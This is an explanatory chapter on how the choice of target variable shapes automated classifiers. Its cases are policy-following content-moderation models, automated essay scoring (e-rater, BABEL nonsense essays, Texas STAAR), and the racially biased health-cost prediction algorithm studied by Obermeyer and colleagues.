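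OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two language models that anyone can download and use as classifiers. A developer supplies a policy with each piece of content, and the model writes out its reasoning and a conclusion. A gaming forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site could supply one on fake reviews. An ordinary classifier estimates P(Y = 1 | X) for the one label Y that its developers chose. These models take the policy as a further input, R, and estimate whether content X breaks R, so a developer can change the target by editing R, without retraining the model.

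People's labels still matter in this design. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its decisions matched those of human experts. The experts' judgments therefore influence how the model interprets policies that other people write.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models on three tests. In the first, a model had to apply several policies to the same text and got credit only if every answer was right. The other two measure F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries.

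| Model | Every policy right | F1 on 2022 data | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The low figures in the first column partly reflect the strict scoring. If a model was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. For ToxicChat, OpenAI gave the models a short prompt adapted from its own policies, but other people had labeled the data, so a model could follow the prompt correctly and still lose points.

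OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these models. Reading a policy for every message is also slow. For its own products, OpenAI uses small classifiers to find content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. The tool also checks the output of OpenAI's image and video generators. In some launches, such checks took up to 16% of the total computing power.

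### Training on contradictory policies

A model can fail to apply a policy it is given. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta trained on a set list of harms, to moderate posts on the social network Bluesky, and included Bluesky's rules in the input. Its F1 on a random sample was 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and including the full policy did not close the gap. Llama Guard apparently still detected the harms it was trained on rather than violations of Bluesky's rules.

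*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prevent this. Its model learned from examples that each contained a policy, a text, and the correct label for that text under that policy. The same text appeared with policies that contradicted one another. For example, a joke about immigrants' accents might break a broad hate speech policy that covers subtle slights but not a narrow one that covers only violent threats. A model that relied on a general idea of hate speech would give the joke the same label under both policies and get one of them wrong, so it had to use the text of the policy to do well.

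This works only if each policy settles what the label should be. To find unclear passages, the team used a method it calls binocular labeling:

1. A person drafted a policy, and a language model reworded it while trying to keep the meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a labeling tool built on GPT-4, labeled the same texts under both versions.
3. The team read only the texts whose labels differed, corrected labels, and revised the policy where its wording had caused the difference.
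4. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

The team did this for seven subjects and wrote four stricter or looser versions of each policy. For some subjects it also made small edits, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups, which gave 15 to 25 policies for each of those subjects. The finished model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card.

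| Test | CoPE (F1) | GPT-4o (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 73% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos data | 84% | 84% | 74% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% |

The test texts and policies were new to CoPE, but all the labels in the table except those for Ethos came from the team's own data sets. That probably favored CoPE, which had learned from labels made in the same way. On Ethos, CoPE had no lead over GPT-4o and was only a point ahead of a version of Llama Guard with fixed categories. The results are good evidence that a small model can learn to follow policies, but weaker evidence that it follows them better than a large one, partly because GPT-4o is well behind current models.

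Chakrabarti and colleagues left out policies that require judging an author's intentions or whether a claim is true, because the text alone is often not enough to determine either. CoPE could not reliably apply Instagram's exception for people who share hate speech to challenge it. Rewriting a policy changes the target, but the model still has only the information in the post.

### How much the wording matters

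A policy's wording is now part of the classifier, so an edit meant only to improve the style may change decisions. *Safety-Flag* (2026) includes tests of this on small language models from 2024. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of acceptable texts. That rate fell to 49% when the researchers paraphrased the instructions, and to 33% when they kept the original wording but swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Qwen 2.5 7B was much steadier, at 21%, 24% and 16% in the same three conditions.

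Swapping the letters could also change which kind of mistake a model mostly made. On an ethics benchmark, Gemma 2 9B wrongly flagged 26% of acceptable texts and missed 6% of violations before the swap, and wrongly flagged 4% and missed 46% after it. Paraphrasing barely affected the model. A forum that used this model would have enforced a far more permissive rule after the swap, even though its policy had not changed.

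Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models with different amounts of policy text. Two of the researchers labeled 4,000 Bluesky posts by the platform's categories, and a third settled disagreements. The models received either short definitions of each category alone or the definitions plus the reasons behind the rules, detailed instructions with exceptions, or both. Detailed instructions cut the share of random posts that models flagged by roughly half and brought their decisions closer to the human labels. Still, 95% to 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same across versions, because most posts are harmless. For example, if a model's flags fall from 80 to 40 in 1,000 posts, 96% of its decisions stay the same, but half the people whose posts it would have flagged are no longer affected.

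Given the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Gemini found 67% of the violations, and 55% of its flags were correct. Bluesky's system found 12% of the violations and had no false positives. Bluesky may have chosen to be cautious, and F1 does not account for that choice.

The models seemed to use only part of the policy. When the researchers asked for supporting passages, Gemma 4 cited only half of the policy's 177 rules. A rule can affect a decision without being cited, but a platform should not assume that adding a rule will change the model's decisions.

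Examples can replace some of a policy's wording. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes storing past cases with their rulings and deciding each new post by a vote among the rulings on the most similar cases. A platform then changes its policy by changing the rulings on old cases. Majumdar and colleagues also tried showing models past decisions instead of rules. Gemini's F1 was almost the same as with rules, at 0.59, but the method took about three times as much time and money.

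### Definitions hundreds of lines long

Another response is to write definitions so detailed that little remains to interpret. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes such definitions, written at the technology company Cisco. Each one, called a constitution, sets out what must be present for a violation, the steps for deciding, rulings on borderline cases, and worked examples. The constitution for harassment is over 300 lines long.

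Previously, a category such as harassment had three definitions: a public description, a workbook for annotators, and a prompt inside the software. These contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment, so the team had to choose between several targets that had shared one name.

To find remaining gaps, Berlin and Swanda have language models from different companies label the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a passage and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects. They then rerun the test cases to check that the change caused no new problems.

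In one experiment, three people and three language models applied the same constitutions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which the members of each group disagreed about whether someone intended harm.

| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Nonviolent crime | 301 | 84 |
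| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

They also compared constitutions with one-paragraph definitions on real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given the paragraph on harassment, and in 0.4 when given the constitution. Other reductions were smaller. For hate speech, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Opus fell from 1.5 to 0.4 per 1,000.

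Part of this improvement may come from narrower definitions. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility toward an AI. A rule that flags fewer conversations leaves less to disagree about, and a rule that flagged nothing would produce perfect agreement. Some categories had very few violating conversations, with as few as 16 for harassment.

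The labels depended more on the definition than on the reader applying it. When GPT-5.4 applied different definitions of nonviolent crime to the HarmBench conversations, the labels from any two definitions differed for 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. Four of the definitions came from published lists of harms. So a developer who reports that a system detects "nonviolent crime" tells readers little about what it flags.

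### Consistency and discretion

Greater consistency makes a label more reliable but not necessarily more valid. Three language models can agree perfectly on a definition of harassment that leaves out what hurts people most. Detecting that omission requires other evidence, such as successful appeals or the views of people who have been harassed.

Researchers disagree about what it means when people depart from a written rule. Cisco's annotators sometimes flagged death threats with no identifiable target, though the constitution required one, and Berlin and Swanda count this as a failure to follow the document. Participants in the study by Balagopalan and colleagues excused items that had a banned feature, but the researchers think these participants were "not obviously making errors". Departures are probably mistakes if the rule's author has thought through the borderline cases, but otherwise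 they may reveal a case the author would have decided differently. A company that replaces its annotators with language models no longer gets this evidence about its rules, unless it keeps some people to judge a sample of cases.

Annotators with vague instructions used to settle thousands of small questions themselves. Now that classifiers can read a written policy, much of that discretion belongs to whoever writes it. One edit to the policy can change the rule for every user. According to *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), this method requires policy staff and engineers, who used to have separate roles, to work together more closely. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

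The companies that train the models also have some discretion. Cisco's constitutions left 191 disagreements between three leading models. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand. In most of these cases, the models had relied on different passages of the same document, and a person could decide only by bringing in a view about how suspicious to be of the user. Berlin and Swanda had tried to fix this by stating a level of caution for each category, but the models interpreted "high" and "moderate" differently. On Bluesky, Gemma 4 labeled some posts rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 labeled them safe, citing the exceptions. A platform that switches from one model to the other changes the rule on rudeness it enforces, even if nobody edits the policy.

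Röttger and colleagues see written guidelines as a source of accountability, because people can read a rule and object to it. People can do this only if the guidelines are published, but Cisco has not released its constitutions, saying that their examples of harmful behavior could be misused. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues had to use rules from Hive, which supplies Bluesky's automated labels.

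Chakrabarti and colleagues hope that small communities will write their own policies instead of accepting those of large platforms. They also recognize that a government could censor its critics by writing its own policy for a model like CoPE. They suggest license terms that forbid mass surveillance, but concede that such terms are hard to enforce.

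## Essay grades: predicting the score a human marker would give

Exam essay markers also apply a written guide, which describes what an essay must do to earn each score. In automated essay scoring, a program gives the scores instead. The construct is writing quality, and the target variable is usually the score a trained human marker gave. Developers judge the program by how closely it agrees with markers.

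The idea of predicting a human marker's score dates from 1966, when Ellis Page scored 276 high school essays with a system that used 32 features. Its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with human scores, according to *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020). Page knew that a computer could not tell whether a student had chosen words well. But it could count the words that were not on a list of common ones, and students with better diction probably use more uncommon words.

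E-rater, one of the best-known modern systems, works in a similar way. Its owner, Educational Testing Service (ETS), runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. E-rater measures about a dozen features of an essay, such as grammar errors, word length and rarity, and the number and length of sections. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that the totals come as close as possible to markers' scores.

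### Quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest measure of success is exact agreement, the share of essays that get the same score from the program and a marker. It treats a miss by one point like a miss by four. Most developers therefore also use quadratic weighted kappa, written κ, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

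Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that got score i from the marker and j from the program, and N is the number of possible scores. Eᵢⱼ is the share that would get i and j if the marker and the program each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them to essays at random. The (N − 1)² cancels out, so κ is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the two scores to the average squared gap expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

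Suppose a marker scores ten essays 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 6. Here is how three programs would do at predicting those scores.

| Program | Exact agreement | Average squared gap | Gap expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both top essays a 5 and matches the marker on the rest | 80% | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.94 |
| Swaps the scores of one top essay and one bottom essay | 80% | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
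| Gives every essay one point less than the marker | 0% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.80 |

ETS recommends a κ of at least 0.7 between e-rater and human markers. A program can meet that threshold without ever agreeing with the marker, as the third program does, so ETS also limits the difference between their average scores to 0.15 standard deviations. The third program's average differs from the marker's by about 0.7 standard deviations. The first program, which never awards a 6, is right at the limit, and it would pass easily if only one essay in 20 deserved a 6.

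### The model that never gave a 6

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a developer whose team worked on an essay-scoring tool used by schools across the United States. The team chose quadratic weighted kappa because it was the most prominent measure in the research literature. The resulting model was accurate for scores from 2 to 5, but it "simply never gave that top score" of 6. Some students submitted 30 to 60 versions of an essay trying to get a 6. The developer eventually switched to a measure that balanced accuracy with some chance of a perfect score.

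The following example, which is not the developer's own calculation, shows one way this can happen. Suppose the best essays get a 6 from 40% of markers and a 5 from the other 60%. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average, 5.4, which rounds to 5. No other essays score higher, so no essay gets a 6.

Even when most markers would give an essay the same grade, a model that predicts the average may give it a different one. If 55% of markers give an essay a 6, 35% give it a 5 and 10% give it a 4, the average is 5.45, which rounds to 5. More training essays would only make the model's estimates of these averages more precise.

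The developer could lower the cut-off for a 6 from 5.5 to 5.4. The best essays in the first example would then get a 6, but agreement with individual markers on those essays would fall from 60% to 40%, so the model would look worse on the test.

### Which essays e-rater overrates

*The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarizes ETS's comparisons of e-rater's scores with human scores for different groups of people. GRE test-takers wrote one essay taking a position on an issue and another analyzing someone else's argument. On issue essays, test-takers from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human markers. On argument essays, African American test-takers averaged 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human markers. Most other differences were small.

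Test-takers from Taiwan share a language with those from mainland China but showed a much smaller gap, so ETS's researchers doubted that language was the cause. They suspected coaching schools in mainland China that have students memorize long, grammatical, general-purpose passages. Markers give less credit for off-topic text, but e-rater could not recognize it.

In a later study, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), five expert markers rescored 403 essays on which e-rater and the original markers had differed most. Their reviews suggested that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, overvalued length and sometimes undervalued content. The study also found that markers seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a marker might give no more than a 2 to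 an essay that ignores the question, however well written it is. In a weighted sum, the essay's length and vocabulary can make up for the missing answer.

ETS replies that these gaps did not affect anyone's GRE score, because it used e-rater only as a check. If e-rater came within half a point of the human score, the human score stood. Otherwise a second person marked the essay, and ETS averaged the two human scores. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second marker. This is a strong safeguard against e-rater's errors, but if the first marker and e-rater both overrate an essay, no second person marks it.

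### Nonsense essays

Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator in 2014 to show how well a meaningless essay could score if it had the right features. The program takes up to three keywords and produces sentences such as "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life". Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that he submitted 38 of its essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, and 16 got a 6, the highest possible score. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

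Length is a useful feature when people write in good faith. While ETS was preparing e-rater for the GRE, it looked at essays that the software had flagged as too long. Among those with 800 to 1,000 words, 35% of issue essays and 74% of argument essays had earned a 6. But a writer can add words without adding quality, so length stops being a reliable sign of quality once people write for the program.

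ETS responded with a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays and found that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. They then trained a second classifier, whose target was whether BABEL or a student had written the essay. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. On 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90, and human markers had given all but one of those a 1 or judged them impossible to score. (The article's abstract gives the number as 76, which is the count for only one of the five writing tasks.)

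The detector used the same features as e-rater. BABEL's words are so rare that the feature values fall outside the range of normal essays, but e-rater's formula adds more points for rarer words. A newer version of e-rater gave many of the BABEL essays lower scores, which Cahill and colleagues still considered much too high.

Perelman objects that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam. Students can memorize long words and pad their sentences, and he expects e-rater to miss both tricks. ETS has some evidence that mild tricks have little effect. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. But 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and the experiment did not test padding.

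### Texas: scores that no human checks

Texas relies on its program much more heavily than the GRE does. The state redesigned STAAR, its annual school tests, in 2023, and they now have six to seven times as many written answers as before. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that automated scoring would save $15 million to $20 million a year and reduce the number of temporary markers from about 6,000 to under 2,000.

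Two markers would normally each score an essay from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar, for a combined total out of 10. According to the Texas Education Agency's technical report *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the scoring engine imitates this arrangement. For each trait, one model learns to predict the first marker's score and another the second marker's. The engine combines the models' probabilities and picks the most likely sum.

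This method can also make top scores rare. Suppose both models estimate a 60% chance of a 2 for ideas and a 40% chance of a 3. The combined score then has a 36% chance of being 4, a 48% chance of being 5, and a 16% chance of being 6, so the essay gets a 5.

In spring 2024, the engine alone scored about 72% of the 9.7 million reading and writing responses. Human markers scored the rest, which included a random 10%, responses with unusual language, and those the engine scored with the lowest confidence. The engine's developers also retrained it during the test period on scores from current markers. The agency told the Austin Chronicle (*Making the Grade*) that it pauses scoring and rescores the affected responses if the engine's scores do not match human scores closely enough.

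Some zeros come from fixed rules. In spring 2024, an essay got a zero without human review if it had fewer than nine words or at least 80% of it matched the passage or the instructions. Among third graders, 9.6% of essays were too short and 5.4% were mostly copied. The agency had told districts in *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024) that human markers scored such responses in the previous round, in December 2023.

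### Did the engine cause the zeros?

The sharp rise in zeros that many school leaders blamed on the engine started before the engine was introduced. Texas Public Radio (2024) reported that about 54% of Houston's fourth graders got a zero for writing in 2023, compared with about 5% in 2021. Humans marked the spring 2023 test.

The engine's first round, in December 2023, is harder to interpret. The teachers' union Texas AFT reported in *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be* that about 8 in 10 answers on the English II exam got a zero, up from about a quarter in the spring. The agency pointed out that most people who take the December exam are retaking it after a low score. It also said that in December 2022 only blank answers got a zero, while the new scoring guide also gives zeros to answers without structure or evidence.

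Lewisville's schools also had a "drastic increase" in zeros, although their students were taking the exam for the first time. This counts against retakes as the explanation, but the new guide could still explain the increase.

The agency's best evidence is the random 10% of responses that people also scored. In spring 2024, the results for every question in this sample met the agency's standards, including the limit of 0.15 standard deviations on the difference between average scores. If the engine had given many undeserved zeros, its averages would probably have fallen well below the markers'. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises the state on testing and testified for it in court, concluded that the zeros reflected a real decline in achievement.

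### What the rescoring showed

Districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore a test for a $50 fee, which the state waives if the score goes up. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that scores rose on 35% of the 5,420 tests Dallas sent in that year, and on about 43% of more than 4,600 the year before. Statewide, scores changed on 28% of about 21,600 rescored tests. At one Dallas high school, seven students went from failing to passing after rescoring.

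These percentages overstate how often the engine is wrong. Districts pick essays that look underscored, and the agency never lowers a score. If the engine and a human marker were equally accurate but disagreed on 40% of essays, half in each direction, rescoring a random batch under the state's rules would raise 20% of the scores and lower none. The agency also said that human markers had originally scored some of the rescored responses.

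The third-grade results are harder to dismiss, because scores rose on 85% of the roughly 450 tests that Dallas sent in, and in nearly 40% of cases they rose by at least four points out of ten. The scoring guide may explain some of these jumps. An essay with a zero for ideas automatically gets a zero for conventions as well. If an expert decides that borderline ideas deserve a 1 instead, and gives conventions a 1 too, the essay goes from 0 to 4 once the state doubles the expert's score to stand for two markers.

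A group of districts sued over the use of automated scoring, among other things, and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". This is correct but awkward as a defense of the engine, because its developers also measure success by its agreement with human markers.

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has automatically rescored the essay when a student is within one point of the next performance level. Those students no longer need someone to risk $50 on a rescore, which the principal of the Dallas high school thought few parents there would do.

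Third-grade writing scores remain in dispute. The Texas educators' association ATPE questioned a 2026 result in which 0% of third graders had mastered writing (*TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*). It listed the essay question, the scoring guide and the automated scoring engine as possible causes. Mistakes also occur without automated scoring. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that an annual review had raised 1.7% of 1.6 million exam scores, and the engine had scored none of the responses involved.

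### Giving the scoring guide to a language model

A language model can read the scoring guide directly, so a school could start using one without thousands of marked essays. The scores then depend on how the model interprets the guide, as with the moderation models that read a written policy.

ETS researchers tested this by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, score 13,121 essays using the guide that human markers had used. According to The Hechinger Report, its scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the markers, and it gave few top scores. Asian American students lost about a quarter of a point more than others. E-rater, by contrast, had tended to overrate essays by students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on an English test. A developer who switches methods therefore has to test for bias again.

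A gap of 0.9 points would far exceed ETS's limit on average differences. Adding 0.9 to every score would fix the average, but Asian American students would still be behind. The Hechinger Report suggested that the model might be fairer if it were prompted to "give out more perfect 6s". But the only reason to think 6s are too rare is that human markers give more of them, so changing the prompt for that reason means using human scores as the target again.

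Newer models may apply a guide better than GPT-4o did. Developers can also train a language model on human scores. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), who work at Cambium, the company that runs the Texas engine, did this in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* Their model agreed well with markers, as measured by κ, exact agreement and average scores.

To check such systems for bias, The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* used about 24,000 essays by US middle and high school students. The data include expert scores, each student's race, gender and economic status, and whether the student was still learning English. ChatGPT's scores can therefore be compared with the experts' scores for each group, but the comparison would not reveal a bias that ChatGPT and the experts share.

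### When the markers are hurried or inconsistent

Human scores are an imperfect standard. ETS, which runs the GRE, acknowledges that markers make mistakes that can systematically bias scores, and some markers are stricter than others. GRE test-takers wrote more than 1.3 million essays in 2012.

If essays go to markers at random, differences in strictness mostly average out in training, which helps explain why e-rater can agree with markers more closely than they agree with each other. In one ETS study of 10,648 issue essays, the correlation was 0.77 between two markers and 0.82 between e-rater and a marker. If each marker's score is the average that many markers would give the essay plus a random error, a program that predicted that average perfectly would have a correlation of √0.77, or about 0.88, with a single marker. E-rater could therefore reach 0.82 and still be a worse judge than a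 large panel of markers.

Averaging markers' scores does not remove the habits they share. If hurried markers all treat length as a sign of quality, the program learns to reward length, and its agreement with them improves. Poor marking can also make it easier for the program to pass the test for acceptable agreement. For short answers, Texas requires the program's κ with human scores to be no more than 0.10 below the κ between two humans. If the humans reach only 0.60, the program needs only 0.50.

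One way around this is to check scores against something other than the same marker's opinion of the same essay. ETS studied 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice, and used the scores from one attempt to predict the total from the other, which was based on at least four human ratings.

| Who scored each essay | Within half a point of the other attempt |
|---|---|
| One human | 72.9% |
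| One human, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
| Two humans | 76.6% |
| One human and e-rater together | 77.7% |

E-rater was at least as useful here as a second human marker, which is good evidence that it measures something lasting about how a person writes. Some of that may be a habit of writing long essays, which markers could have rewarded both times.

The developer that had trouble with the missing 6 checked more directly, by printing out essays and asking employees who had been teachers why each essay had received its score. This takes time, but it can reveal that a score has no good justification, which a measure of agreement cannot do.

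### What students learn to write for

Perelman warns that "what is tested becomes what is taught", and expects teachers to drill word lists and padded five-paragraph essays if machines do the grading. Schools in Brownsville, Texas, have already added automated scoring tools to their lessons to get students used to them. Kevin Brown, who leads the state's association of school administrators, told The Texas Tribune that human markers had rewarded students for originality and worried that computers might not. The state says its engine avoids penalizing unusual answers by sending them to human markers.

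Students wrote to a formula for human markers too. Perelman cites a case from Brooklyn College, described in 1983, in which a batch of placement essays used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers noticed the pattern, but a program that gives credit for transition words would have given the essays higher scores for it.

So far, the claim that automated scoring makes students write worse is mostly a prediction. Texas could test it by having experienced teachers score a random sample of essays every year, using the same scoring guide and with plenty of time. If the engine's scores rose over several years and the teachers' scores did not, students would probably be learning to write for the engine.

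## Health need: the program that predicted cost

Hospitals that want to find their neediest patients have no overall score for need, because nobody grades patients' need the way a marker grades an essay. They do have bills, so many US health systems have chosen patients for extra care with software that predicts how much each person's treatment will cost.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these algorithms. They had its inputs, scores and target, which companies usually keep secret, as well as the patients' later medical records. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, and that changing the target removed much of the difference.

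### The care-management program

High-risk care management gives patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The program is expensive, so health systems use software to decide which patients to enroll. By industry estimates, such risk-prediction tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

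Ideally, places would go to the patients who would benefit most, but finding them would mean estimating how each patient would do with and without the program. Health systems instead try to predict need, assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. Need is already a substitute for benefit, and it may be a poor one. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that accurate predictions do not always lead to better outcomes. They cite a Wisconsin system that predicts which students will drop out of school but seems to have had little or no effect on the students.

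The algorithm in the *Science* study predicted a patient's total medical spending in the next year from one year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Its developers left out race. At the hospital in the study, it automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment. Patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

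The main sample included 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patents between 2013 and 2015, all insured. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Because this count doesn't distinguish mild from severe illness, Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at test results. At the same risk score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anemia than white patients.

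To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They replaced healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it until the next pair was equally sick. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the gap was, but a real program could not expect to match it, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which nobody knows at enrollment.

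### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The algorithm did well at the task it was trained for, and its scores were calibrated for cost among both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147, and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Comparing overall averages would not have exposed the problem either, because Black patients had higher costs than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and slightly higher scores.

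Black patients were sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. Among people with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of treatment a year for white patients and $1,500 for Black patients. A white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four both cost $6,000, so a perfect cost model gives them the same score. If the program admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000, a white patient needs four conditions to get in and a Black patient needs five. In the researchers' words, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". The Oracle Test would have revealed this before anyone trained a model.

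Leaving out race did not help because last year's bills contain the same gap as next year's. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits this case to study which features developers should use when the label is biased. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects how easily a person can get care, so removing it could make a model worse at predicting cost but better at ranking patients by need.

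Obermeyer and colleagues discuss two likely reasons for the lower spending but do not determine how much each contributed. Poorer patients may struggle to get to appointments or to take time away from work and children, even if they have insurance. Race can also affect relations between patients and doctors. In one trial, Black patients who were randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

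Predicting cost was reasonable in some ways, because the program was partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But care management mainly works by preventing crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system that cared only about money would have a reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

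### Three labels, three groups of patients

The researchers tested this by training three models on the hospital's data. The models used the same method, left out race, and differed only in their labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in data kept out of training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
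|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained on. Compared with the patients selected by the model trained on total cost, those selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for about a quarter less of the total cost, but had 41% more chronic illness and included nearly twice the share of Black patients. The two groups accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs, which the program has the best chance of reducing. A team that compared the models by how well they predicted total cost would still have picked the one trained on total cost.

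The hospital's doctors could correct the scores but made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores, at the real enrollment rates, would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. After accounting for risk scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company kept the same patients, features and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

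### The response from regulators and companies

The study did not name the manufacturer, but news reports identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive and called the results "unlawful in New York", whether or not anyone had intended them. In the letter, also quoted in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the regulators objected that past spending favored white patients because they had had better access to care.

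Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to select patients. Doctors at the hospital in the study did see information from patients' records before deciding whom to enroll, but the enrollment figures show that it did little to correct the bias there. Other hospitals may have done better.

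Obermeyer's team continued to work with the developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The 84% reduction came from a test on the manufacturer's data, so it shows that a better target was available but not that hospitals received a new version. Other companies could also use the study's definition of bias to check their products, as the actuarial firm Milliman did with its own risk models in 2020.

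### Combining several outcomes

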